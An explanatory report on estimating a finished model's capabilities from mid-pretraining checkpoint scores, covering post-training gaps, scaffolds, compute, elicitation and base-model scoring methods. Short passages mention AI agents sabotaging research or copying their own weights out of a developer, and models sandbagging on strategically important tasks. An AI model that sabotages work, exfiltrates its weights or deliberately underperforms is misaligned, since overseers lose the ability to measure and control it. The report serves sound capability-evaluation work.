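# Correcting mid-run capability measurements for the gap between base and post-trained models

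## Base models, post-training and why a mid-run score needs correcting

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and code, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, which produces the assistant or agent that people use. They can test it at any point, but midway through the first stage it may score far lower than it would once finished. To estimate the finished model's capabilities from that early score, they have to correct it, and the right correction depends on the training in between.

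### From pretraining to a working agent

In an example coding task, a Python library's function for counting the days between two dates doesn't work correctly when the interval includes 29 February. A user has filed a bug report, some of the library's tests fail, and the task is to change the code so that those tests pass.

In *pretraining*, the network receives text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical parameters, its *weights*, to make the actual next token a little more probable. It repeats this over web pages, textbooks, papers and code. This favours correct text only to the extent that correct text is likely. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point to textbooks that print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. After training on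 such pages, a base model may complete a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong, because that is a plausible continuation. Similarly, bug reports on the web are often followed by another user's complaint about the same problem, so the base model may well continue the bug report with a second complaint instead of a fix, regardless of what it has learned about leap years.

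Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during the run. Each checkpoint is a working model, so developers can test it before the run ends. Late in pretraining, developers often change the data to include selected mathematics, questions and answers, code, and transcripts of agents at work. This stage is called *mid-training*. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), frontier models now include such a stage, though developers have published little about how they build it.

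*Post-training* comes next. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model still learns to predict the next token, but now on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Chan and colleagues describe a procedure in which special markers separate the instruction from the response, and only the response tokens count towards the training signal. The text after the response marker is always a successful reply, so the most likely continuation of the bug report is now a proposed fix. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no example response. The model produces many attempts, a program or another model scores them (here, by running the library's tests), and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

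A finished coding agent also has a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools. The model only produces text, so the scaffold picks out a command in that text, runs it, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. This lets the agent find the file with the date function, edit it, run the tests, see that one still fails and revise the edit. Ordinary scaffolds rely on chat markers and a prescribed format for tool calls. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* that base models used in these scaffolds often produce malformed or unstable runs. A base model can write the correct edit but score zero because the format is wrong. The people who run the system also choose how much *inference-time compute* to use, for example by allowing longer reasoning before each step or several separate attempts.

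How much of the finished agent's skill is already in the base model is disputed. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour learned in pretraining. One of its examples is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose developers raised its average score on their own evaluations from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Another is mathematics, where RL on a few thousand prompts can far surpass fine-tuning on millions of worked examples. The opposing view is that post-training teaches specific new skills, and the essay grants that it can. The dispute matters for correcting a mid-run score because, if post-training mainly draws out existing behaviour, the checkpoint holds most of the information needed to predict the finished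 score, and the difficulty is extracting it. If post-training teaches new skills, some of that information is in data the checkpoint has not been trained on.

### Pass@1 and bits per byte

The simplest score is *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a model repairs the date function in three attempts out of ten, its estimated pass@1 on that task is 30%, and its benchmark score is the average over all tasks. If the model gets k attempts and credit for any success, the measure is *pass@k*. Pass@1 suits finished systems but works much less well for base models on long tasks with tools. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that untuned models score near zero on these tasks because they cannot operate the scaffold. When every checkpoint scores near zero, pass@1 cannot distinguish the strong ones from the weak ones.

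*Bits per byte* (BPB) avoids the problem, because it requires no attempt at all. The tester takes a text that already exists, such as a correct repair of the date function, and computes how low a probability the model gives it:

BPB = −(1/B) × Σⱼ log₂ P(tⱼ | all text before tⱼ)

Here the tⱼ are the tokens of the repair and B is its length in bytes. A lower BPB is better. Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Suppose the repair is 40 bytes long and one model splits it into ten tokens, giving each a probability of 1/4. Each token contributes 2 bits, so the total is 20 bits and the BPB is 0.5. A second model splits the same text into five longer tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits. Its loss per token is twice as high, but its total is also 20 bits, so its BPB is the same.

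Yu and colleagues apply the measure to coding agents. They replay a successful run by a strong finished model, rerunning the tests after every code change to find the step where they first pass. They then compute the BPB that a base model gives to that one step, with all earlier steps as context. They acknowledge a weakness in this method, which is that two edits can get nearly the same BPB when a single character makes one pass and the other fail.

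### Why test a model that is not finished

Some dangers arise before anyone outside the company can use the model. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that agents a developer uses internally could sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company, and that a test just before release comes too late to catch this. Protections also take time to build. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for safeguards against theft of the weights before the developer builds a model that reaches a certain level of cyber capability, which the developer can only do by forecasting its models' capabilities.

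Companies have begun to act on early evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary signs that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing work and slowing the model's development as a result. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, when the finished system does not yet exist.

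The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, also commits signatories to "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as amounts of training compute or stages of development. METR's example framework implements this as a test at every doubling of effective compute and another after each phase of post-training. But these lighter tests need not follow the code's Appendix 3. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains, that appendix contains the requirement to use state-of-the-art *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation that bring out what a model can do. The code therefore lets developers use less elicitation at the stage when a model needs it most.

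Developers do not always explain how they account for the gap. One developer promises evaluations "during training", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores that developer's framework 0% on describing how improvements from post-training enter the assessment.

### The correction as a function

Suppose a base checkpoint scores *b* on some test and the post-trained system later scores *p* on it. A correction is a function *f* such that *p* ≈ *f*(*b*). Both scores need a stated protocol, since *b* depends on more than the weights. Qin and colleagues, for example, used a scaffold they had adapted to base models and got pass@1 scores above 30% from two untuned models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports graded by tests.

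The simplest candidate adds a constant, *p* ≈ *b* + *c*. It assumes post-training adds the same number of points whatever the base score. This cannot hold over the whole range, because a checkpoint at 95% cannot gain 15 points, but it might hold in the middle. The assumption fails if two checkpoints go through the same post-training and their gains differ by more than chance variation in the test would produce.

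Using a constant multiplier, *p* ≈ *m* × *b*, instead means assuming that post-training scales up existing success in proportion, so that a model twice as good before is twice as good after. This fails when *b* is zero, because the prediction is then zero for every value of *m*, and a single checkpoint that scores nothing before post-training and solves some tasks after it would refute the assumption. When *b* is above zero, ratios *p*/*b* that differ from one checkpoint to the next would be evidence against it.

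The two models that Qin and colleagues followed through post-training allow a first check on both the constant and the multiplier. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 34.2% to 49.4%, and MiMo-V2.5 from 37.7% to 74.0%. Adding Qwen's gain of about 15 points to MiMo's base score predicts 53%, and multiplying by Qwen's ratio of about 1.44 predicts 54%. Both predictions are about 20 points too low. The comparison is rough, because the base models ran in the adapted scaffold and the post-trained models in the standard version, and Qin and colleagues call it descriptive. The two models also come from different developers with different recipes. The result therefore counts against a universal constant, but a constant might still hold for one developer's recipe.

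The two versions of OLMoE Instruct illustrate a more general problem. They started from largely the same pretraining but scored 35 and 48. If one value of *b* can lead to two values of *p*, no function of *b* alone can predict *p* correctly in both cases.

That leaves a fitted function with further inputs, *p* ≈ *f*(*b*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The extra inputs might be BPB on correct solutions, pass@k, model size, or the kind and amount of post-training the model will get. An analyst estimates the function from models whose *b* and *p* are both known, assuming that *p* depends on the inputs in the same way for the new model. The analyst then tests the function on models left out of the fitting. It has failed if its predictions for them are inaccurate and no better than guessing the average *p* of past finished systems.

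It is not settled whether suitable inputs exist. Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared ten base models with their finished versions, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Their BPB measure ranked the base models almost exactly as SWE-bench Verified later ranked the finished ones, with a correlation of 0.964. For base scores on HumanEval, a set of short function-writing problems, the correlation was −0.394. Singhal and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, found that base-model proxy metrics did not correlate reliably with results after post-training, and they instead evaluated checkpoints by putting each one through a short, fixed SFT run. A developer could use the BPB ranking to choose between checkpoints, but would still need a fitted curve to turn BPB into a predicted score. Ten pairs of models are few for fitting that curve, and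 very few if the function has several inputs.

Chan and colleagues would object to any such correction, because they hold that a base model's output is not a genuine attempt at the task and so findings about base models do not carry over to finished ones. This is a strong objection to reading *b* as a measure of how well the model reasons, but a correction only requires *b* and *p* to move together in a stable way. They may do so even if the base model's right answers are by-products of predicting text. The training objective does not guarantee this stability, so it has to be shown with data.

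### What "base model" now covers

Base models are now less clearly defined than the discussion above assumes. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a study of writing style, used OpenAI's old davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model because the researchers could not rule out that developers had trained newer base models on other models' output.

Mid-training makes it even harder to say where the base model ends and post-training begins. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, often with data in instruction format. *OctoThinker* (2025) says one purpose of the stage is to prepare the model for post-training. The Interconnects essay counts mid-training as part of post-training, so its "base model" comes from an earlier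 point in training than the model most technical reports test under that name.

The confusion comes from what mid-training contains. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training mix of about 40% reasoning, much of it written out step by step, 30% code and agent transcripts, and 30% general chat. A checkpoint from the end of that stage has already been trained on tool calls and whole coding sessions before SFT begins. Qin and colleagues describe a similar sequence for their own model, with questions and instructions in the second of five pretraining stages and agent transcripts from the third onward. Even a small share of instruction data can raise scores. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), including 7% instruction data late in pretraining added roughly 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

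Two scores labeled "base" can therefore differ in how far they are from the finished system's score. Suppose an analyst estimates the gap from checkpoints trained only on ordinary text, then applies it to one that has already trained for a month on bug reports, repairs and test logs. Part of the gain that post-training used to provide is already included in *b*, so the correction counts it twice.

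## Deciding which finished system the correction should predict

The function *p* ≈ *f*(*b*) needs a definite *p*, but people can turn the same base weights into many different finished systems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU to post-train each of four small open base models for each of seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, science, function calling, writing and health advice. The base models averaged 7.5% when they had to answer in a chat format, mostly without examples, and 18.1% with a few worked examples and no chat format. The best agent's versions averaged 23.2%, and the developers' own instruction-tuned releases averaged 51.1%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0% from a team of agents with the same base weights and time limit.

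| Finished system | Average score | Points above the 7.5% base score | Points above the 18.1% base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in Rank and colleagues, March 2026 | 23.2% | 15.7 | 5.1 |
| *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | 39.0% | 31.5 | 20.9 |
| Developers' releases | 51.1% | 43.6 | 33.0 |

The correction for one set of weights can therefore range from 5 to 44 points. The developer's release is not always the highest of these targets. On function calling, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B for that single test and reached 89%, while Google's release of the same model, built as a general assistant, scored 67%. On competition mathematics, however, the releases averaged 29%, against 11% for *TrainExplorer*.

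### Three possible targets

A developer can aim the correction at its own planned release. This target is the easiest to calibrate because the developer has data from earlier releases made with similar recipes. It is a poor target for dangerous capabilities, because a released model has usually also learned to refuse harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. With further training, the model soon scored high on the same questions. A correction fitted to the release scores would have been negative for those questions.

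Another target is the best system obtainable today, without refusals and with the strongest scaffold and largest token budget the developer can manage. The European code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which is roughly the same target.

If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, what others could build from them within a year matters. An estimate then has to specify who those others are. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for RL, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and applied OpenAI's own RL methods to a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss. In aggregate, the resulting model performed below o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) justifies this approach on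 the grounds that testing should include ways a malicious party "could feasibly modify the model". The starting checkpoint had already been through extensive post-training, so the gain in this experiment is only the last part of the gap between a base model and a finished one.

A year of improving methods is harder to account for than a particular attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a red team can stand in for a particular adversary but probably not for the entire machine learning research community, whose methods may improve radically after a release. Developers can forecast such improvements or repeat the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating it works while the weights are on secure servers, because developers can still respond to a bad result. Once the weights leave those servers, developers have to rely mostly on the forecast.

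### The parts of the gap

The gap has four parts: the change in weights, the scaffold, inference-time compute, and any improvement in these after the date of the estimate. Write S(w, s, c) for the score with weights w, scaffold s and compute c. Let the subscript 0 stand for the conditions of the base test and 1 for the best finished system of today, and let L be later improvement up to the target date. Then

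p − b = [S(w₁, s₀, c₀) − S(w₀, s₀, c₀)] + [S(w₁, s₁, c₀) − S(w₁, s₀, c₀)] + [S(w₁, s₁, c₁) − S(w₁, s₁, c₀)] + L

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the correct total, but the size of each part depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a base model scores 5% in a basic scaffold and 7% in a better one that it can hardly operate, while the post-trained model scores 30% and 38%. Training accounts for 25 points and the scaffold for 8 if the weights change first, but training accounts for 31 and the scaffold for 2 if the scaffold changes first.

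The effects of scaffold and compute are also hard to separate. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a scaffold that has the coding agent Codex stop and report a difficulty before it continues. On a set of interactive games, the scaffold raised both the average score and the average number of tokens used. The extra reasoning may explain the better scores, but an agent that gets further in a game also uses more tokens because it has more of the game to play.

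### A measurement on GPT-4

METR measured much of this sequence in a March 2024 study to estimate roughly how large the safety margin in its example evaluation protocol should be. The margin has to allow for further work by the developer and by outsiders who obtain the weights. METR called the techniques "post-training enhancements", a term Davidson (2023) had used for methods such as fine-tuning, web browsing and step-by-step prompting. One can also express their effect as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve the score by the same amount.

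The study used 195 tasks in 12 families. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight, and most of the rest was coding and computer work, such as repairing a faulty server. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that point. METR intended this budget to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use.

The first comparison changed only the weights, apart from a prompt adjustment. Both models ran in a basic scaffold with tools for running Bash commands and Python code. The pretrained model gpt-4-base, with a demonstration of agent behaviour in its prompt, solved 5±2% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release of GPT-4 solved 30±6%. METR gives the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded scores, and found it comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold.

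It then kept the June 2023 weights but switched to OpenAI's chat and function-calling format and added tools for browsing, vision, file editing and structured reasoning. It also added a *reward model*, a version of the same model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This agent scored 38±6%. The extra 8 points were not statistically significant, and they combine the effects of scaffold and compute, since the reward model roughly doubled the tokens needed for the same number of steps. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

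METR lists several reasons for caution about these numbers. It chose tasks difficult enough, but not too difficult, to give some signal for these agents, and it kept some task families only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved something in them, which may exaggerate the differences. It spent only a day or two on prompting gpt-4-base, so part of the 26 points may come from weak elicitation of the base model. Other limits may have led METR to understate the possible gains. The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI may have optimised less and left more to gain. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, and it did not try obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It also put less effort into the GPT-3.5 agents, so it may have overstated the distance between the two model generations.

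### Scaffolds and compute on newer models

For models from 2025 and 2026, scaffold gains still look smaller than training gains on average, but they are no longer reliably small. The studies of these models give less direct evidence than METR's because they start from post-trained models, and their comparisons between models reflect differences in pretraining as well as post-training.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses public leaderboards to estimate how much of the variation between agents comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. It expresses an agent's ability in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and a term for that particular pair. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the model accounted for 88% of the variance, the scaffold for 8% and the pair for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5% among the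 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. The scaffold's share rose to 38% over all 166 runs, but that figure is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. The model's share is large partly because the submissions span three years of very different models.

The same analysis indicates how well such a split can predict. The average error was 7.4 points for SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared elsewhere, but never together, and 11.2 points when only one of the two was known. A new checkpoint is always an unknown model, so the larger error is more relevant.

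For a single model, a change of scaffold can matter as much as post-training did for GPT-4. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, or 14 points higher if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. However, all the models ran with reasoning switched off, and one scaffold had a different set of tools.

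The gap between the best and worst scaffolds also differs from the improvement over a scaffold that already works. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured that improvement by the length of task a model can complete. Claude Code beat a simple general-purpose loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Opus 4.5, about what chance would give, and Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Similarly, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected coding scores that ranged across scaffolds from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Opus 4 and 4.5. The spread also shrinks in log-odds, from about 0.8 to 0.2, so the higher scores alone do not explain the narrowing, though the second range covers only three scaffolds.

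A scaffold's effect varies by task, so the correction can't use a fixed number of points for it. In *ISO-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up the software that runs language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 46.2% of the tasks from one codebase in Claude Code and 28.2% in a scaffold called TRAE. On a second codebase, it succeeded on 26.7% in Claude Code and 80.0% in TRAE. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers a possible explanation from another benchmark, CORE-Bench. Agents used direct fixes 82% of the time in the Codex scaffold and 49% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, and direct fixes succeeded more often than rewrites. If scaffolds push models towards particular strategies, their effect will depend on how well a model carries out those strategies.

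Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models and found, contrary to Bulut, that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. In some cases a better scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. But they controlled for price before making the comparison, which probably removed much of the difference between models, because better models tend to cost more. Their result is useful for estimating what an attacker could do on a small budget, and Bulut's for estimating what the best system could do.

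The effect of inference-time compute varies just as much by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports results at token budgets well above those evaluators typically use. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. Going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though that test used only 12 problems. Letting models submit more than once added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. Any correct submission counted, so the measure is closer to pass@k than to pass@1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it was not. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a correction fitted to older models at a small budget may be too low.

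Later improvement is the least certain part, and it can be large even when the base weights never change. The best result on the ten-hour post-training test rose from 23.2% to 39.0% in about eight months. Most of that rise did not need a specialised system, since *TrainExplorer* also lists 36.2% for an ordinary coding agent with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems can also improve the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs after writing a scaffold for itself. It gained the most from scaffolds that stronger models wrote for it. The best of these coded in patterns from the benchmark, so the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

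### Base models or helpful-only models

Another disagreement is over whether evaluators should test the base model directly or a *helpful-only* model, which developers train to follow instructions without training it to refuse.

The argument for predicting the base model's performance is that post-training can hide a skill without removing it. If trainers rewarded a chess model for close games and penalised it for winning, its rating would drop below the base model's, even though it would need to play very well to lose narrowly to opponents of every strength. A model may also show some skills best in the format of its pretraining data, which for chess is mostly standard game notation and rarely conversation.

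Those who prefer helpful-only models reply that developers want their models to be good at software and agent work, so post-training raises those scores. This view fits the result for gpt-4-base, which scored 5% even with a demonstration in its prompt. Its supporters accept that a released model may refuse or make little effort on tasks such as cybercrime, but they expect a small amount of further training to fix that. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss an extra stage of RL that rewarded compliance. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

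Redwood Research also points out the practical advantage of using one helpful-only model for many evaluations. It says helpful-only training would probably expose and remove a general reluctance to do harm, as long as that training included some dangerous tasks. But it warns that the method could fail if *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, is confined to a few strategically important tasks that the training never touches. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself can address this if the model would also sandbag on the training examples and the training signal penalises it for doing so.

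The helpful-only model is the better choice of *p* for a mid-run estimate of dangerous capability, because it can follow instructions and use tools without refusing. *b* still comes from the base checkpoint. By the chess argument, if the base model beats its helpful-only version on some task, post-training has hidden or damaged a skill, so the estimate for that task should not fall below the base score.

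### What to write down before fitting

Before fitting a correction, an analyst should record the post-training recipe, scaffold version, token budget, number of attempts and date. The recipe should include the amount of training, whether the model is trained to refuse requests, and whether the training is for general use or for one test. Bulut found that scores from repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than measurement error allows, and suggests that this is partly due to differences in scaffold versions and attempt budgets. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits significantly raised models' scores.

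Evaluators should specify whether the token budget includes input and reasoning as well as output. Along with the number of attempts, they should specify which attempt counts and whether the agent learns that an earlier one failed. The estimate assumes only methods known by the specified date, and the safety margin covers anything discovered later.

For the coding agent that repairs the date function, a full target might be the helpful-only model after the developer's planned SFT and RL, running in version 2.0 of the developer's scaffold. The model would have at most 10 million tokens per task, including input and reasoning, and one submission without feedback. Methods would be limited to those available on 1 December 2026.

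## Getting a fair score from a base model

The base models that Rank and colleagues used scored more than twice as high with a few worked examples as in a chat format. Let *b*\* be the score that the same weights get under a procedure that suits them. The apparent gap then has two parts:

p − b = (p − b\*) + (b\* − b)

The first part of the gap is what post-training, scaffold and compute add. The second is measurement error in the base score, which an analyst can remove without training anything. Nobody can know *b*\* exactly, because a better prompt may exist, so in practice analysts use the best score from a stated list of formats.

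### Three ways to score one question

Suppose a multiple-choice test asks which date comes after 28 February 2024. The table gives invented but typical probabilities for a base model.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. 1 March | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| B. 29 February | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| C. 30 February | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| D. 27 February | 0.12 | 0.02 |

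In *letter scoring*, the tester shows the model the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", then compares the probabilities of the four letters. This model picks A, which is wrong. The letters have similar probabilities because the model has not yet learned to connect each letter with the option beside it.

In *full-answer scoring*, the tester leaves out the options and compares how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question. The model gives "29" a probability of 0.50 and then "February" 0.80, so "29 February" scores 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. "1 March" scores 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. The model now picks B, so the weights do contain the answer.

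The tester can also let the model write freely and use a *parser*, a program that extracts the answer from the text. This model might write "29 February, because 2024 is a leap year", and then continue like a worksheet, with a question about 31 December and the answer "1 January". A parser that takes the last date will extract 1 January, and one that looks for a letter will find nothing, so the model gets no credit in either case.

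Full-answer scoring gives long answers lower probabilities because their probabilities are the product of more factors, so testers usually average over the tokens. Options such as "none of the above" make no sense when the model can't see the others. A common phrase can also score higher than a correct but unusual one. Testers mostly score finished systems on the text those systems write, so *b* and *p* will often come from different methods. A correction can account for this if the analyst fits it to data scored with the same pair of methods.

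### Examples, templates and wording

*Few-shot examples* are worked questions that the tester places before the real one to show a base model what kind of text should come next. The score depends heavily on which examples the tester chooses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. It scored 36.0% without examples, 34.6% with one example from Qwen's official set and 49.8% with four. With one algebra problem from the researchers' own training data as the example, it scored 59.0%.

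Examples in the prompt can also lower a base model's score. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) measured pass@20 on a benchmark of clinical calculations. Examples raised base Kimi-K2's score from 76% to 89% but lowered base SmolLM-3B's from 62% to 45%.

A *chat template* is a fixed set of markers that show which text is the user's and where the assistant's reply begins. A tuned model has seen its template throughout post-training and depends on it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models consistently lost accuracy without the template. For a base model, the template may be unfamiliar text that makes a good answer less likely.

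Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the prompt template can change a base model's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when it saw only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat template, and 0.0% with a template from DeepSeek's R1 work that describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions joined directly to their answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the instruction-following of Qwen2.5 base models to synthetic pretraining data, and warns that these models may not represent base models in general. The Llama and DeepSeek base models that Liu and colleagues tested answered questions more often with a suitable template than without one, so leaving out the template is not a safe default.

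Even irrelevant wording can change the score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen's default prompt scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler scored 68.8%, the highest of the five. The parser could read 84% of the answers with the filler and 93% with a careful prompt that scored only 61.6%, so differences in readability do not explain the ranking. Adding an instruction to solve the problem using Python raised the default score by 15 points, although the model could not run code. Shao and colleagues found that this model was right much more often when it reasoned in code, so a prompt may help by making the model more likely to use a better method.

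### Stopping rules, token limits and parsers

A tuned model has learned to end its reply, but a base model often continues with another question, as in the date example. The tester therefore needs a *stopping rule*, such as ending the output as soon as the model writes "Problem:". The rule must match the prompt, because this one will never apply if the examples begin with "Question:". It will also cut off the answer if a model repeats "Problem:" before solving anything.

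A tight token limit penalises whichever model writes more. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL-trained models with the models they started from. The starting models had already learned to reason at length, so they were not base models, but the same error can affect any long answer. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from how often a model finished within the limit. On the problems where RL had improved both completion rates and scores at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% at that limit and the RL-trained models scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

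Parsers can cause the same problem by accepting only one format. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, scored a small instruction-tuned model in two ways during RL. The strict score required the right answer inside a prescribed wrapper, while the lenient score required only the right answer. Over a short run, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of outputs with the wrapper rose from 9% to 53%, but the lenient score changed much less. Much longer training raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so RL also improved the reasoning, though more slowly.

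A parser can also disadvantage the tuned model. Munjal and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the instruct version on MATH-500 by 88.8% to 78.0% under one grader. A second grader, which handles mathematical notation more flexibly, gave 85.2% and 84.4%, shrinking the lead from 10.8 points to 0.8. The researchers sampled the two versions differently, so neither lead is a clean estimate of the gap, but the change between graders shows how large a parsing error can be.

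A better parser can't recover an answer that the model never wrote. Wang and colleagues had another language model grade the outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B regardless of format, and the score was 35.8%, almost the same as the parser's 36.0%. The prompt had led the model to write poor answers, and only changing the prompt could fix that.

### Unsteady scores and rankings that disagree

These errors are especially troublesome during pretraining, when developers want to compare checkpoints that may differ only slightly. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's scores on several benchmarks rose and fell almost at random during training, and that base scores could rank models in the wrong order. With an ordinary instruction prompt, the base Llama-3.1-70B scored 17.7% on CMath, a Chinese school mathematics test, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.6%.

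BOSE replaces letter scoring with full-answer scoring. For written answers, it uses a few worked examples in a plain layout of "Problem:" and "Solution:", and stops the output if the model begins a new problem. With this method, the 70B model scored 76.1% on CMath and the 8B model 53.4%, as their sizes would suggest. Over six benchmarks, the 70B model's average rose from 6.5% to 49.2%. Both the examples and the layout contributed, since adding examples to the instruction prompt gave only 12.9% and the plain layout without examples gave 25.6%. Qwen2.5-72B gained only 2 points from the full method, which fits the view that Qwen's base models already follow instructions.

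Luan and colleagues measured stability with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which here compares the ranking of checkpoints by score with their ranking by amount of training. If *s* is the share of checkpoint pairs that both rankings put in the same order, then τ = 2*s* − 1, so 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Average τ between score and training | 1B, original | 1B, BOSE | 2B, original | 2B, BOSE |
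|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three multiple-choice benchmarks | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Six written-answer benchmarks | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| All nine | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The improvement was largest for the smaller model on multiple-choice questions. On Minerva Math, a set of hard problems, BOSE made the scores less stable for both model sizes, perhaps because the models could solve too few of the problems under any prompt. Stability is also an incomplete criterion. Using it assumes that ability rises throughout training, and a score can rise smoothly without predicting how well the finished system will perform.

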